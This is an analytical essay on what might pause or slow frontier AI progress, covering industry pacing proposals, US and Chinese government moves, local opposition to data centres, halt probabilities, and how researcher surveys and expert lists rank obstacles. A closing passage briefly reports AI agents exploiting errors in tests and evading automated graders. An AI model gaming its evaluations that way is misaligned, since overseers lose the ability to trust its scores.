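Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune after Anthropic's August pause that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Amodei made a proposal on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It had three steps, as Amodei recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

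1. Companies give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
2. Democratic governments and the industry together control the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, giving evaluators full access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to control the pace of AI development, and Elon Musk supported the idea. OpenAI then made the same commitment. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

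The second step requires a measure of capability that every company accepts. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a shared limit on capability and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. He suggested, for example, measuring how well a model predicts text after pretraining. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks unknown new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70.

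The companies test on different data, though, so their scores aren't comparable. Reinforcement learning can also make a model more capable without changing its pretraining score, so a company could stay under a ceiling on that score alone and still set capability records. Pachocki recognises the problem and wants to combine several measures.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about what to limit. Amodei wants a regulator to block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless their safeguards have improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a safeguard is good enough, but a cap would also slow research that poses no danger.

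OpenAI published its own plan on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It would require companies to show adequate safeguards at one level of capability before moving to the next. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not say what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without penalties, the plan depends on every leading company choosing to comply.

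### What governments have done

A legal ban needs a definition of the forbidden training, inspectors who can enter data centres, and penalties large enough to matter to companies worth over a trillion dollars. To stop progress worldwide, it also needs the cooperation of other countries that can build leading models.

The US government opposes anything of the kind. President Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and neither commitment limits training.

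Some members of Congress want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. Even Amodei's proposed law would slow the leading companies without stopping them.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and planned a hotline for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. None of these commitments requires either government to delay training AI systems.

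A ban in the United States alone would probably not cause a halt. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would beat the last American record before twelve months had passed without a new one. Their shortage of chips might delay them, especially if they learn a lot from American models, which would no longer be improving.

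### Competition and lasting stops

Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that powerful AI has great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He calls even a six-week delay substantial when American companies are usually only a few months apart. Stopping for a year would be far more expensive for Anthropic, which can meet its spending commitments only if its revenue keeps growing. Its customers would have little reason to stay if a competitor's models were a year better.

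Yet companies have stopped several times without waiting for their competitors. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so. He also believes competition can spread caution. He says that when new employees tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it.

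Competition with China is also a weaker argument against a pause than it sounds. The blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts China would push the frontier much further if American companies stopped. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. Under his plan, if China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. He believes making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any lead America has.

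A company that pauses alone can lose customers to competitors that carry on, so such pauses will probably be short. A stop that applied to every company would avoid this problem, and managers might even welcome a law requiring a pause they are afraid to make alone. A halt of a year or more is therefore more likely to come from governments than from companies, but the governments of the two leading countries currently show no sign of wanting one.

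### Opposition to data centres

People who oppose a data centre near their home often care more about electricity bills, noise or water than about the pace of AI. Their opposition can still affect that pace, because developers need building permits and grid connections.

So far, the effects have been local. Texas has paused some grid approvals, but in late November OpenAI's campus in Abilene was slightly ahead of Epoch AI's June forecast. A pause on approvals mainly affects sites that have no connection yet, so any loss of compute would come later. Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause large new data centres, but the governor vetoed it. Maine has none of the largest AI sites, so the bill would have mattered mostly as an example for other states.

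Counts of blocked projects make the opposition look more powerful. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, adds up the announced value of American projects that ran into organised local resistance. In its first report in 2025, it counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. Its next report gave a total of $98 billion for a period of about three months.

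In such a total, a $10 billion project that opens six months late counts as much as one that never opens. The total also includes the announced value of projects that might have failed anyway for lack of money or power. If a developer loses a vote in one county and builds in the next, the total rises by the project's full value, even though its computing power arrives only a few months late. A better measure would follow each project for two or three years and record how much capacity opened, where, and how late.

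Local opposition has probably delayed some sites by months, but it has not visibly reduced the world's AI compute, and most of the largest sites are on schedule. Opposition would become a serious obstacle if several of the states with the most data centres stopped issuing permits at the same time. Companies that cannot get a grid connection could generate their own electricity, but they would still need permission to build.

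### Putting a probability on a halt

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession offers a starting estimate of the chance that a deliberate stop will halt AI progress next year. After *n* years without an event, the rule puts the chance of a first one in the next year at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). The largest training runs have grown quickly since 2010, and no deliberate stop has halted the field in those 17 years, which gives 1/19, or about 5%. Counting only the four years since GPT-4 came out gives 1/6, or 17%. These estimates are very rough, because the rule would give the same answers for any other event that had never happened over the same periods.

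There are some precedents in other technologies. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and about seven months later they replaced most of that moratorium with safety rules. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years from late 1958, despite their rivalry, but France tested its first bomb during that time. Competitors can therefore stop together for years, but a country outside the agreement may carry on.

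A forecaster can also break a halt into steps and estimate each one, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The numbers here are invented, for a halt that begins by the end of 2028:

| Step | Chance, given the steps before |
|---|---|
| AI causes a disaster that the public can't ignore | 40% |
| The United States then bans the training of more capable models | 25% |
| China and other countries stop too, or fail to pass the frozen record | 30% |
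| The ban lasts long enough for twelve months without a record | 50% |

The product is 1.5%, but the total should be somewhat higher because Congress could also pass a ban without a disaster. The table is most useful for deciding in advance how to react to news. After a disaster, the estimate would rise to about 4%, and after an American ban to 15%. If China then signed an agreement that let inspectors into its data centres, the estimate would reach about 50%.

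Another six-week delay at Anthropic would barely change these numbers, because the company can't complete any step after the first alone. A law giving a US agency the power to block training runs would change them much more, even if the agency had not yet used that power.

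## What researchers answer when asked what holds AI back

A forecaster can ask AI researchers what holds them back instead of calculating how far the supply of each input can grow. Researchers know things outsiders can't measure, such as which experiments they gave up for lack of chips. But their answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2022 survey, the same researchers ranked people first on one question, compute on another and better algorithms on a third.

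Most surveys of AI researchers ask for predictions rather than what holds AI back, as O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers questions from April and May 2026 about when rapid AI progress might come and how AI would affect the United States. Someone who expects slow progress may be thinking of chips, laws or missing ideas, and a date alone doesn't show which.

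### Interviews about automating AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were at universities. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5.

That gap is small for so few people. If nobody named both, chance alone would split 16 people at least that unevenly about one time in five. The interviews were also about whether AI systems could take over AI research, which is a narrower subject than AI progress as a whole. Compute may limit that more than it limits ordinary progress, because automated researchers would need chips for their own reasoning as well as for experiments.

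None of the 14 core questions was about constraints. The interviewers raised them in follow-up questions, so a researcher who never mentioned data may have been talking about something else. The 11 mentions of compute aren't equivalent either, because some researchers saw an engineering problem that more construction would solve, and others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth.

Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Field and colleagues discuss this separately from compute and data, but a reader who treats it as a shortage of good ideas could rank that shortage first, ahead of compute. One researcher at a leading company also called human time "a very key constraint on progress", though one that automation would remove. Field alone sorted the answers into these groups, so nobody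 knows whether a second reader would have reached the same counts.

Answers also varied by employer. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvement, while those at universities more often thought AI would need conceptual breakthroughs.

### Whether current methods are enough

The best-known survey result about obstacles comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 researchers worked on the association's report from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and surveyed 475 others. Of those surveyed, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

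AAAI sought responses from its whole community. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. The Decoder reports that 53% came from North America. Probably few of them have trained one of the largest models, since only a handful of companies do.

Like LeCun's claim about language models, this answer is about an end point, so it could be right even if models keep setting records on the ECI for years. It also doesn't show what respondents thought would fall short, since someone who expected the world to run out of chips would have ticked the same box as someone who distrusted the design of language models.

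Press reports made the result sound stronger than it was. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models. A researcher who gives scaling a 30% chance of working could also answer "unlikely", and few people would call those odds a dead end. The article also presents reasoning models as a promising way forward, though a respondent could reasonably have counted them among current approaches.

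In a smaller, more recent poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were enough, and 26.2% said they might be. That is 54 people who thought a breakthrough was needed and 47 who thought current methods would or might be enough, a difference too small to show which view is more common.

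The fall from 76% to 52% could equally reflect a change of mind after two years of progress or a difference in the questions. AAAI asked how likely scaling was to succeed, while Cybernews asked whether AGI required a breakthrough and offered a middle answer. The two surveys also recruited different people. Within the Cybernews poll, changing only the goal made a large difference. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts, would require a breakthrough.

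Some of the answers are inconsistent. In the same poll, 23 people said AGI already exists, but only 20 said current methods are enough to produce it, so at least three people who believe AGI exists weren't sure that current methods could create it. People filling in a short online form probably don't check their answers against each other, so differences of a few points shouldn't be given much weight.

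### One group of researchers, several rankings

The most detailed survey of what researchers lack dates from 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) carried it out, mostly in June. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses from people in the United States who build or study AI systems. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

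CSET asked about the same few inputs in several ways. Respondents rated how important each had been to the project they considered their most significant of the past five years. They chose what they would spend the extra money on first if their current project's budget doubled. They also said how strongly they agreed that various factors had caused AI's progress over the past decade and would cause it over the next.

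| Question | People | Data | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to own project | 90% | 51% | 52% | Not asked |
| First use of a doubled budget | 52% | About 20% | About 20% | Not asked |
| Strongly agree it caused the past decade's progress | 32% | 47% | 59% | 31% |
| Strongly agree it will cause the next decade's | 35% | 44% | 40% | 53% |

Part of the drop in the first column comes from the wording of the questions. The first question referred to people's "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills", and hardly anyone will deny that their own best work took skill. The last two referred instead to having more researchers in the field.

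One of the first two questions let respondents rate every input as extremely important, while the other made them choose a single first use for extra money. The researchers CSET surveyed still put people first when they had to choose, which makes that result more convincing than the 90%.

This result is still about single projects. A professor with twice the budget can hire a programmer from the laboratory next door, but that doesn't give the field another programmer. The shortage a researcher notices most may therefore differ from the one that slows the whole field. When CSET asked about the field, people ranked fourth out of five factors for the past decade and last for the next. The table omits one of the five factors, greater support for AI projects.

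Respondents ranked compute first among the drivers of past progress but fourth for future progress, while algorithms rose from last to first. They may have expected compute to grow more slowly, or hoped that their own kind of work would matter more. The survey can't separate these explanations because CSET asked what would drive progress, and a driver isn't necessarily an obstacle. For example, someone might name compute as the main driver because they expect chips to be cheap and plentiful.

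CSET also asked how often researchers had rejected, revised or abandoned projects for lack of resources. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one because of compute. These answers describe actual decisions, so they are better evidence than opinions about the field. But they leave out projects that researchers never considered because they avoid whole areas where they expect to lack resources. For example, a researcher who gave up on large models years ago no longer has any large projects to reject. One respondent was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

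The order changed again when respondents ticked what they would like from the government. Grants received 325 votes, compute 268, data 238 and technical staff 148. People had come first in two of the earlier questions, but here technical staff came behind both compute and data. Gelles and colleagues suggest this is because compute is useful for almost any project, while support staff might be outsiders whom the researchers had not chosen.

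CSET concluded that governments can't treat compute as an all-purpose way to speed up or restrain AI. That conclusion is fair for the average researcher in 2022. But the respondents who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, and Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was limiting progress towards more general models. The few people who train those models also set the records on the ECI, so a survey in which they are a tiny minority is a poor guide to what might prevent new records.

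### Fixed lists and free answers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts "what are the research approaches that might contribute the most" to AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Respondents could tick any of 17 options. Cognitive science was ticked by 47.9%, artificial neural networks by 39.6%, faster hardware by 37.3% and large datasets by 35.5%, while 32.5% ticked methods that nobody knew yet.

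Gelles and colleagues summarise the results as some methods first, then computing, then data. Of the 17 options, twelve were particular methods, one was hardware and one was datasets. Four of the methods ranked above hardware, which came fifth, and the other eight ranked below datasets, which came sixth. The gap between hardware and datasets was only about three people.

Müller and Bostrom put this question first to make respondents think about what such AI would involve before giving a date for it. They described the options as an eclectic mix, "not of much significance". Later readers have treated the answers as a ranking, which Müller and Bostrom did not intend.

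How an author divides a list of obstacles can partly decide their order. If the list splits chips into lithography, packaging and memory but keeps "better methods" as one item, the votes for chips may be spread over three items. If respondents can tick several items, chips may instead fill three of the top five places.

Free answers avoid this problem, but someone has to sort them into categories afterwards. O'Donovan and colleagues used both formats with the same 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, though they asked about worries rather than obstacles. When respondents picked harmful effects from a list, the top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When they wrote down their single biggest worry, the top three were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Privacy, the category closest to the use of data without consent, got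 only 4.0%.

A list of obstacles reminds people of ones they wouldn't have thought of, and can let them tick a minor concern alongside a major one. A single free answer captures only what they think of first, so it might favour whatever was in the news that week.

O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 open-ended answers into 51 categories, and some of the boundaries are debatable. They put the worry that AI "can be misused in the wrong hands" under misuse, although it would fit malicious use at least as well. A single category combining the two would have included up to 20.5% of respondents, more than twice as many as named misinformation. Grouping "not enough GPUs" and "not enough electricity" together as compute can similarly change a ranking of obstacles.

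### How far wording can move an answer

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has found that wording has an especially large effect on their answers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the project's latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers gave 2042 as the date with a 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

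An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. Yet it was 56 years later, and AI Impacts isn't sure why. The 2023 round had a similar gap, with Korzekwa and others at AI Impacts reporting 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The date for tasks moved by only five years between the two rounds, less than a tenth of the difference that the question's wording made.

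Researchers have probably thought more about when AI will overtake them than about whether chip packaging or training data is the bigger obstacle, so their opinions on obstacles are unlikely to be firmer than their forecasts of when that will happen. A five-point lead for chips over data in a survey that used only one wording doesn't show that chips matter more.

An average can also hide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave 81%, and another quarter gave 30%. If experts were this divided over obstacles, an average ranking might match few of their views.

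### Who answers

| Survey | When | Invited | Answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| Gelles and colleagues | 2022 | At most about 31,000 | 533 | At least 1.7% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 182 | 25 | 14% |

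The CSET figure assumes that the centre wrote to everyone on its list. If it invited fewer people, a larger share answered. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everybody who opened the questionnaire. Their analysis covers 4.3% of those they invited. AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed 1,580 of its 2,052 answers.

Suppose that 10% of the researchers invited to a survey answer, and 60% of them name compute as the main obstacle. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6%, if all the others disagree, to 96%, if they all agree. Neither extreme is plausible, but inviting more researchers doesn't narrow the range unless a larger share of them answers. A survey with 4,000 responses can therefore be less reliable than one with 200 if its response rate is lower.

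Survey organisers can partly check whether the people who answered differ from those who didn't. In 2023 AI Impacts compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. Such a check covers only what the organisers know about the people who didn't answer, so it can't show whether those people held different opinions.

Who is invited can matter even more. About two-thirds of Müller and Bostrom's responses came from people at conferences that the two had organised or hosted. At the conferences on general AI, 46% of respondents chose whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software), while none of the 29 most-cited authors did. Without those attendees, the option's overall share would have been about 16% instead of 29%. If the other options had kept their shares, it would have dropped from joint ninth place to fourteenth.

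Surveys that find participants through academic papers probably miss many of the people who know most about shortages at the leading companies. AI Impacts thinks researchers at those companies were underrepresented in its latest round, because the companies now publish less in the conferences and journal it took addresses from. Field and colleagues did reach such researchers, but found ten of their 25 participants through professional connections and earlier participants. People are likely to recommend others who take the subject as seriously as they do.

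Adding insiders to a sample doesn't necessarily improve it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite sociological research predicting that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step away. Field and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with company researchers more confident about the path ahead. Participants suggested that insiders have watched earlier doubts turn out to be wrong, that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have to impress investors. At universities, by contrast, reviewers reward criticism, and some academics feared that talk of explosive progress would damage their reputations. Averaging the two groups wouldn't remove either bias, so it is better to report their answers separately.

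### A better questionnaire

AI Impacts has come closest to asking about a binding constraint. Its 2022 survey included questions, described by Gelles and colleagues, about how far AI would have come if past supplies of researchers, data, compute, funding and algorithms had been different, for example half as large. The change is the same for every input, so the answers are comparable. In an earlier survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, most experts expected unlimited compute to raise progress by 50% or more, but there was no matching question about data or talent, so we can't tell whether they would have ranked compute first.

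A question about halved inputs has two weaknesses. Half as much funding would also have bought fewer chips, so respondents need to know whether to count that effect. More importantly, the question measures how much an input matters but not how likely it is to run short. If halving compute did twice as much damage as halving data, but data were three times as likely to fall that short, data would be the bigger obstacle.

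AI researchers can estimate what a shortage would do to their work, but few of them know the delivery times for memory or gas turbines. A careful survey would include questions about supply for people who buy chips or plan power stations, and combine their answers with the researchers' estimates.

For a halt, the researchers' part could be short:

1. What, if anything, do you expect to slow or halt AI progress worldwide by the end of 2028?
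2. How likely is it that, by then, twelve months will pass without any company setting a new record on the ECI?
3. If that happens, how likely is each item on this list to be the main cause? (The answers must add up to 100%.)

The free-response question has to come first so that the list doesn't suggest answers to it. The second question is essential because two people can both rank chips first but disagree about how likely a halt is. If one sees a 1% chance of a halt and the other a 40% chance, and both blame chips half the time, their estimates for a halt caused by chips are 0.5% and 20%. A ranking alone would show them in agreement. The last two questions also need separate versions for a slowdown, since the most likely cause of a slow year may not be able to cause a halt.

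The organisers should also split the sample randomly and give each half a slightly different list, for example one with "compute" and one with "chips" and "electric power" as separate items. If chips and power together get 15 points more than compute alone, a ten-point lead for compute over data means little. Publishing the anonymous free answers would let other people sort them again and check whether the ranking holds.

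## Comparing expert lists that answer different questions

Four recent lists of obstacles come from a research group, an international panel of experts, a company laboratory and a sceptical academic. All four include chips, power, data and money, but they explain different outcomes, so this overlap doesn't necessarily mean they agree. None of them ranks all its entries.

### Four written lists

*AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI published in September 2025, contains at least two lists. The summary lists investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and new ways of making AI as reasons why trends in AI might change by 2030. A later chapter covers only the growth in training compute and lists investment, data, power, chips and latency. Epoch AI thinks developers can solve the technical problems until 2030 and calls investment the largest uncertainty. This puts investment first on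 the second list but doesn't rank the other four. Investment may not be the most likely obstacle, though, because an event with a 50% chance is more uncertain than one with a 90% chance, but less likely.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, lists three bottlenecks. Only one, the falling economic return on extra compute, is clearly an obstacle. Another is that AI may not speed up AI research much, which would mean that progress misses a possible boost. The third is slow adoption by customers, which doesn't make the models worse but could reduce the money available for the next ones.

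The same report includes scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which are more useful here. In these scenarios, progress stalls if larger training runs stop producing worthwhile gains, developers can't get enough compute or other inputs, investment drops sharply, or no major new methods appear. It slows if current methods prove hard to extend, investors see lower returns, and hardware, data and energy run short. Bengio and colleagues don't rank these causes.

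Their summary is a poor substitute for the full text. It gives data and energy as examples of what might slow progress, but the technical supplement concludes that energy probably won't stop compute from growing this decade. Someone who copied only the summary would list energy as a leading obstacle, even though the authors expect the United States to manage it.

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, consider what could slow the step from AI that matches people to AI that outperforms large organisations. In June 2026 they listed six frictions:

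- a shortage of good data
- demand for money, chips and energy that grows too fast
- limits of today's neural networks
- research that gets harder as the easy discoveries run out
- an "abstraction barrier"
- deliberate slowdown

The abstraction barrier is the idea that AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity.

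Genewein and colleagues say that their list is incomplete and that the importance of each entry is an open question. For each entry they name developments that might counter it, and sometimes estimate the effect. Keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. AI research may get harder in the same way, but a company could run more AI systems as researchers instead of training people. Genewein and colleagues expect the compute available for this, adjusted for better methods, to grow tenfold a year, which would be enough to run 18 times as many AI researchers in about 15 months.

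They acknowledge that this growth rate includes a 2.5-fold annual rise in spending. If spending stayed flat, better chips and methods would give 4.5-fold annual growth, and the same increase would take about 23 months. That is still quick, but the increase is only in researchers, not in the experiments they need.

The sceptical list, in Kebande's *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026), has the broadest subject. It names nine challenges to the combined growth of AI's capabilities, investment, infrastructure and social influence. Three of them aren't obstacles to better models. "Societal disruption" is a consequence of AI, "benchmark saturation" makes progress harder to measure, and "governance lag" means rules arrive too late, which is nearly the opposite of a deliberate stop. The other six are a shortage of human-written data, compute costs, energy demand, training on AI-written text, weak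 reasoning and speculative investment. Kebande's table gives no size or date for any of them.

### Putting the lists side by side

Four steps make such lists comparable:

1. Record what each list is meant to explain, and its date.
2. Sort the entries into common categories, leaving out any that wouldn't slow progress.
3. Mark a category as missing if the author doesn't mention it. Don't put it last.
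4. Compare two lists only on pairs of categories that both of them rank.

Sorting the entries into common categories takes the most judgement. The entry on resources from Genewein and colleagues covers money, chips and energy, so it belongs in three categories. Three of their other entries belong under methods. Genewein and colleagues ask AI assistants that summarise their paper not to compress the list. The request is reasonable, but fitting the list into a common table requires compressing it.

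"Diminishing returns" is harder to place because Kebande doesn't say which kind is meant. Epoch AI distinguishes several things people mean when they say that scaling is hitting a wall. Scaling laws might break down, or they might hold while models disappoint on useful tasks. Both would be limits of current methods. People may also mean that scaling still works but chips, power, data and money are getting harder to find, which is a supply problem. Epoch AI found this last version convincing, but found little public evidence that scaling laws are breaking down.

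In the table, "listed" means a source names an obstacle without ranking it. The ranks cover only the categories shown, and "compute" includes chips.

| Source and date | Subject | Compute | Power | Data | Methods | Money | Deliberate stops | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's calculation, 2024 | Limits on the largest training run by 2030 | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
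| Epoch AI, summary, 2025 | Departures from trend by 2030 | Listed | Listed | Missing | Missing | Listed | Listed | Missing |
| Epoch AI, compute chapter, 2025 | Limits on growth in training compute | Joint 2nd | Joint 2nd | Joint 2nd | Missing | 1st | Missing | Missing |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Stalled or slower progress by 2030 | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Missing | Missing |
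| Genewein and colleagues, June 2026 | The step to superintelligence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Missing |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | AI that improves AI | Listed | Missing | Listed | Missing | Missing | Missing | Listed |
| Kebande, September 2026 | AI's combined growth | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Missing | Missing |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Approaches that might contribute most | 1st | Missing | 2nd | Listed | Missing | Missing | Missing |
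| Gelles and colleagues, 2022 | Drivers of the next decade's progress | 3rd | Missing | 2nd | 1st | Unclear | Missing | 4th |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 | Limits on automated AI research | 1st | Missing | 2nd | Listed | Missing | Missing | Listed |

The "unclear" entry is the survey's fifth factor, greater support for AI projects, which could mean money or friendlier policy. The AAAI and Cybernews surveys have no row because their relevant questions were only about whether current methods are enough.

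Deliberate stops are missing from most rows, including all three surveys. Bengio and colleagues mention export controls and differing national rules, but as barriers in a passage about adoption. Neither of their two slow scenarios includes a decision to stop. Money is missing from the 2024 calculation and from Cunningham and colleagues' list of limits on AI research, which contains labour, data and several uses of compute.

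None of the four written lists includes a shortage of memory chips, probably the scarcest component in late 2026. Genewein and colleagues discuss "memory bandwidth", but that is the speed at which chips move data. Epoch's 2024 calculation did account for memory chips. A list that includes only "chips" can turn out to be right but is too general to help anyone decide which component to order early.

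Ranking obstacles by how many lists name them would be unreliable because the written lists aren't independent. All four use Epoch's data, and Epoch researcher Anson Ho helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. If Epoch had overestimated how much power AI needs, the error could appear in all four.

### Measuring agreement

Kendall's tau is a statistic that scores how well two rankings agree:

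tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs

Two rankings agree on a pair of items if both put the same item ahead. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and rankings that agree on as many pairs as they disagree on score 0.

Epoch's 2024 calculation gave a range for each of four limits. By the low ends of the ranges, the order from tightest to loosest is power, data, chips, latency. By the high ends, it is power, chips, latency, data. Four items form six pairs:

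| Pair | Ahead at the low ends | Ahead at the high ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and data | Power | Power | Agree |
| Power and chips | Power | Power | Agree |
| Power and latency | Power | Power | Agree |
| Chips and latency | Chips | Chips | Agree |
| Data and chips | Data | Chips | Disagree |
| Data and latency | Data | Latency | Disagree |

Tau is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33, even though both orders come from the same forecast. A random order of four items would score at least that high 38% of the time. Tau also weights every pair equally, but both orders put power first, which probably matters more to a reader than whether data or latency comes last.

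Answers to two different questions can agree even less, even when the same respondents give them. In the survey by Gelles and colleagues, respondents ranked the drivers of progress as compute, data, people, algorithms for the past decade, and as algorithms, data, compute, people for the next. Only two of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings, so tau is −0.33. People led algorithms by only one percentage point in the ranking for the past decade, and tau would be 0 if that pair were reversed.

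Tau is least informative when two rankings share only two items. The interviews by Field and colleagues and the survey by Gelles and colleagues have only compute and data in common. With one pair to compare, tau can only be 1 or −1. It is 1 for the survey's answers about the past decade and −1 for its answers about the next decade. Two unrelated rankings agree perfectly half the time when they share two items, one time in six with three items, and one time in 24 with four.

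The order from the interviews also reflects how often participants mentioned each obstacle, not how anyone ranked them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which covers the same interviews, quotes a participant who saw no necessary limit "other than maybe data" and who might well have ranked data first.

Sometimes two rankings can't be compared. Epoch's 2024 calculation and the compute chapter of *AI in 2030* both include power, chips, data and latency. But the chapter ranks those four equally, and the only item it ranks above them, money, is not in the 2024 calculation. Tau is therefore undefined, because no pair of items is ranked in both lists.

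If we treated a missing item as last, money would be last in 2024 and first in 2025. Its order relative to each of the other four items would reverse, so tau for those four pairs would be −1. Epoch would seem to have completely changed its mind, when it had only left money out in 2024.

### Why the lists disagree

Expert lists can conflict because their authors ask different questions about the same event. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than the earlier GPT-4o on a test of difficult science questions, roughly in line with its extra compute, and treats this as evidence that scaling still works. Bengio and colleagues accept that the model improved as scaling laws predicted, but add that OpenAI discontinued it anyway, which suggests that more scale doesn't always bring a proportionate economic return. Both can be right, because Epoch AI was looking at test scores and Bengio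 and colleagues were looking at economic return.

Estimates can also conflict because they use different definitions. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet has about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and say that training sets are already close to that limit. Epoch AI's estimate for all public human text is 10 to 100 times as large. If training sets grow 2.7-fold a year, they would take two to five years to grow from the lower estimate to the higher one. Much of the difference probably depends on which text counts as high quality. Llama 3's training set already exceeded 10 trillion tokens, so developers evidently use text that a strict definition would exclude.

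*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* predicts that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028, while Epoch AI expects data to last until 2030. These dates don't necessarily conflict, because Epoch AI's forecast also counts synthetic data.

A list can also change in response to new evidence. Genewein and colleagues later added a seventh obstacle, the "evaluation problem", in which powerful AI systems can exhaust the available tests or exploit errors in them, so that scores no longer guide improvement. They cite the incidents of summer 2026, in which groups of AI agents behaved in ways that automated graders weren't built to catch. The list's subject hadn't changed, so the new evidence probably prompted the addition.

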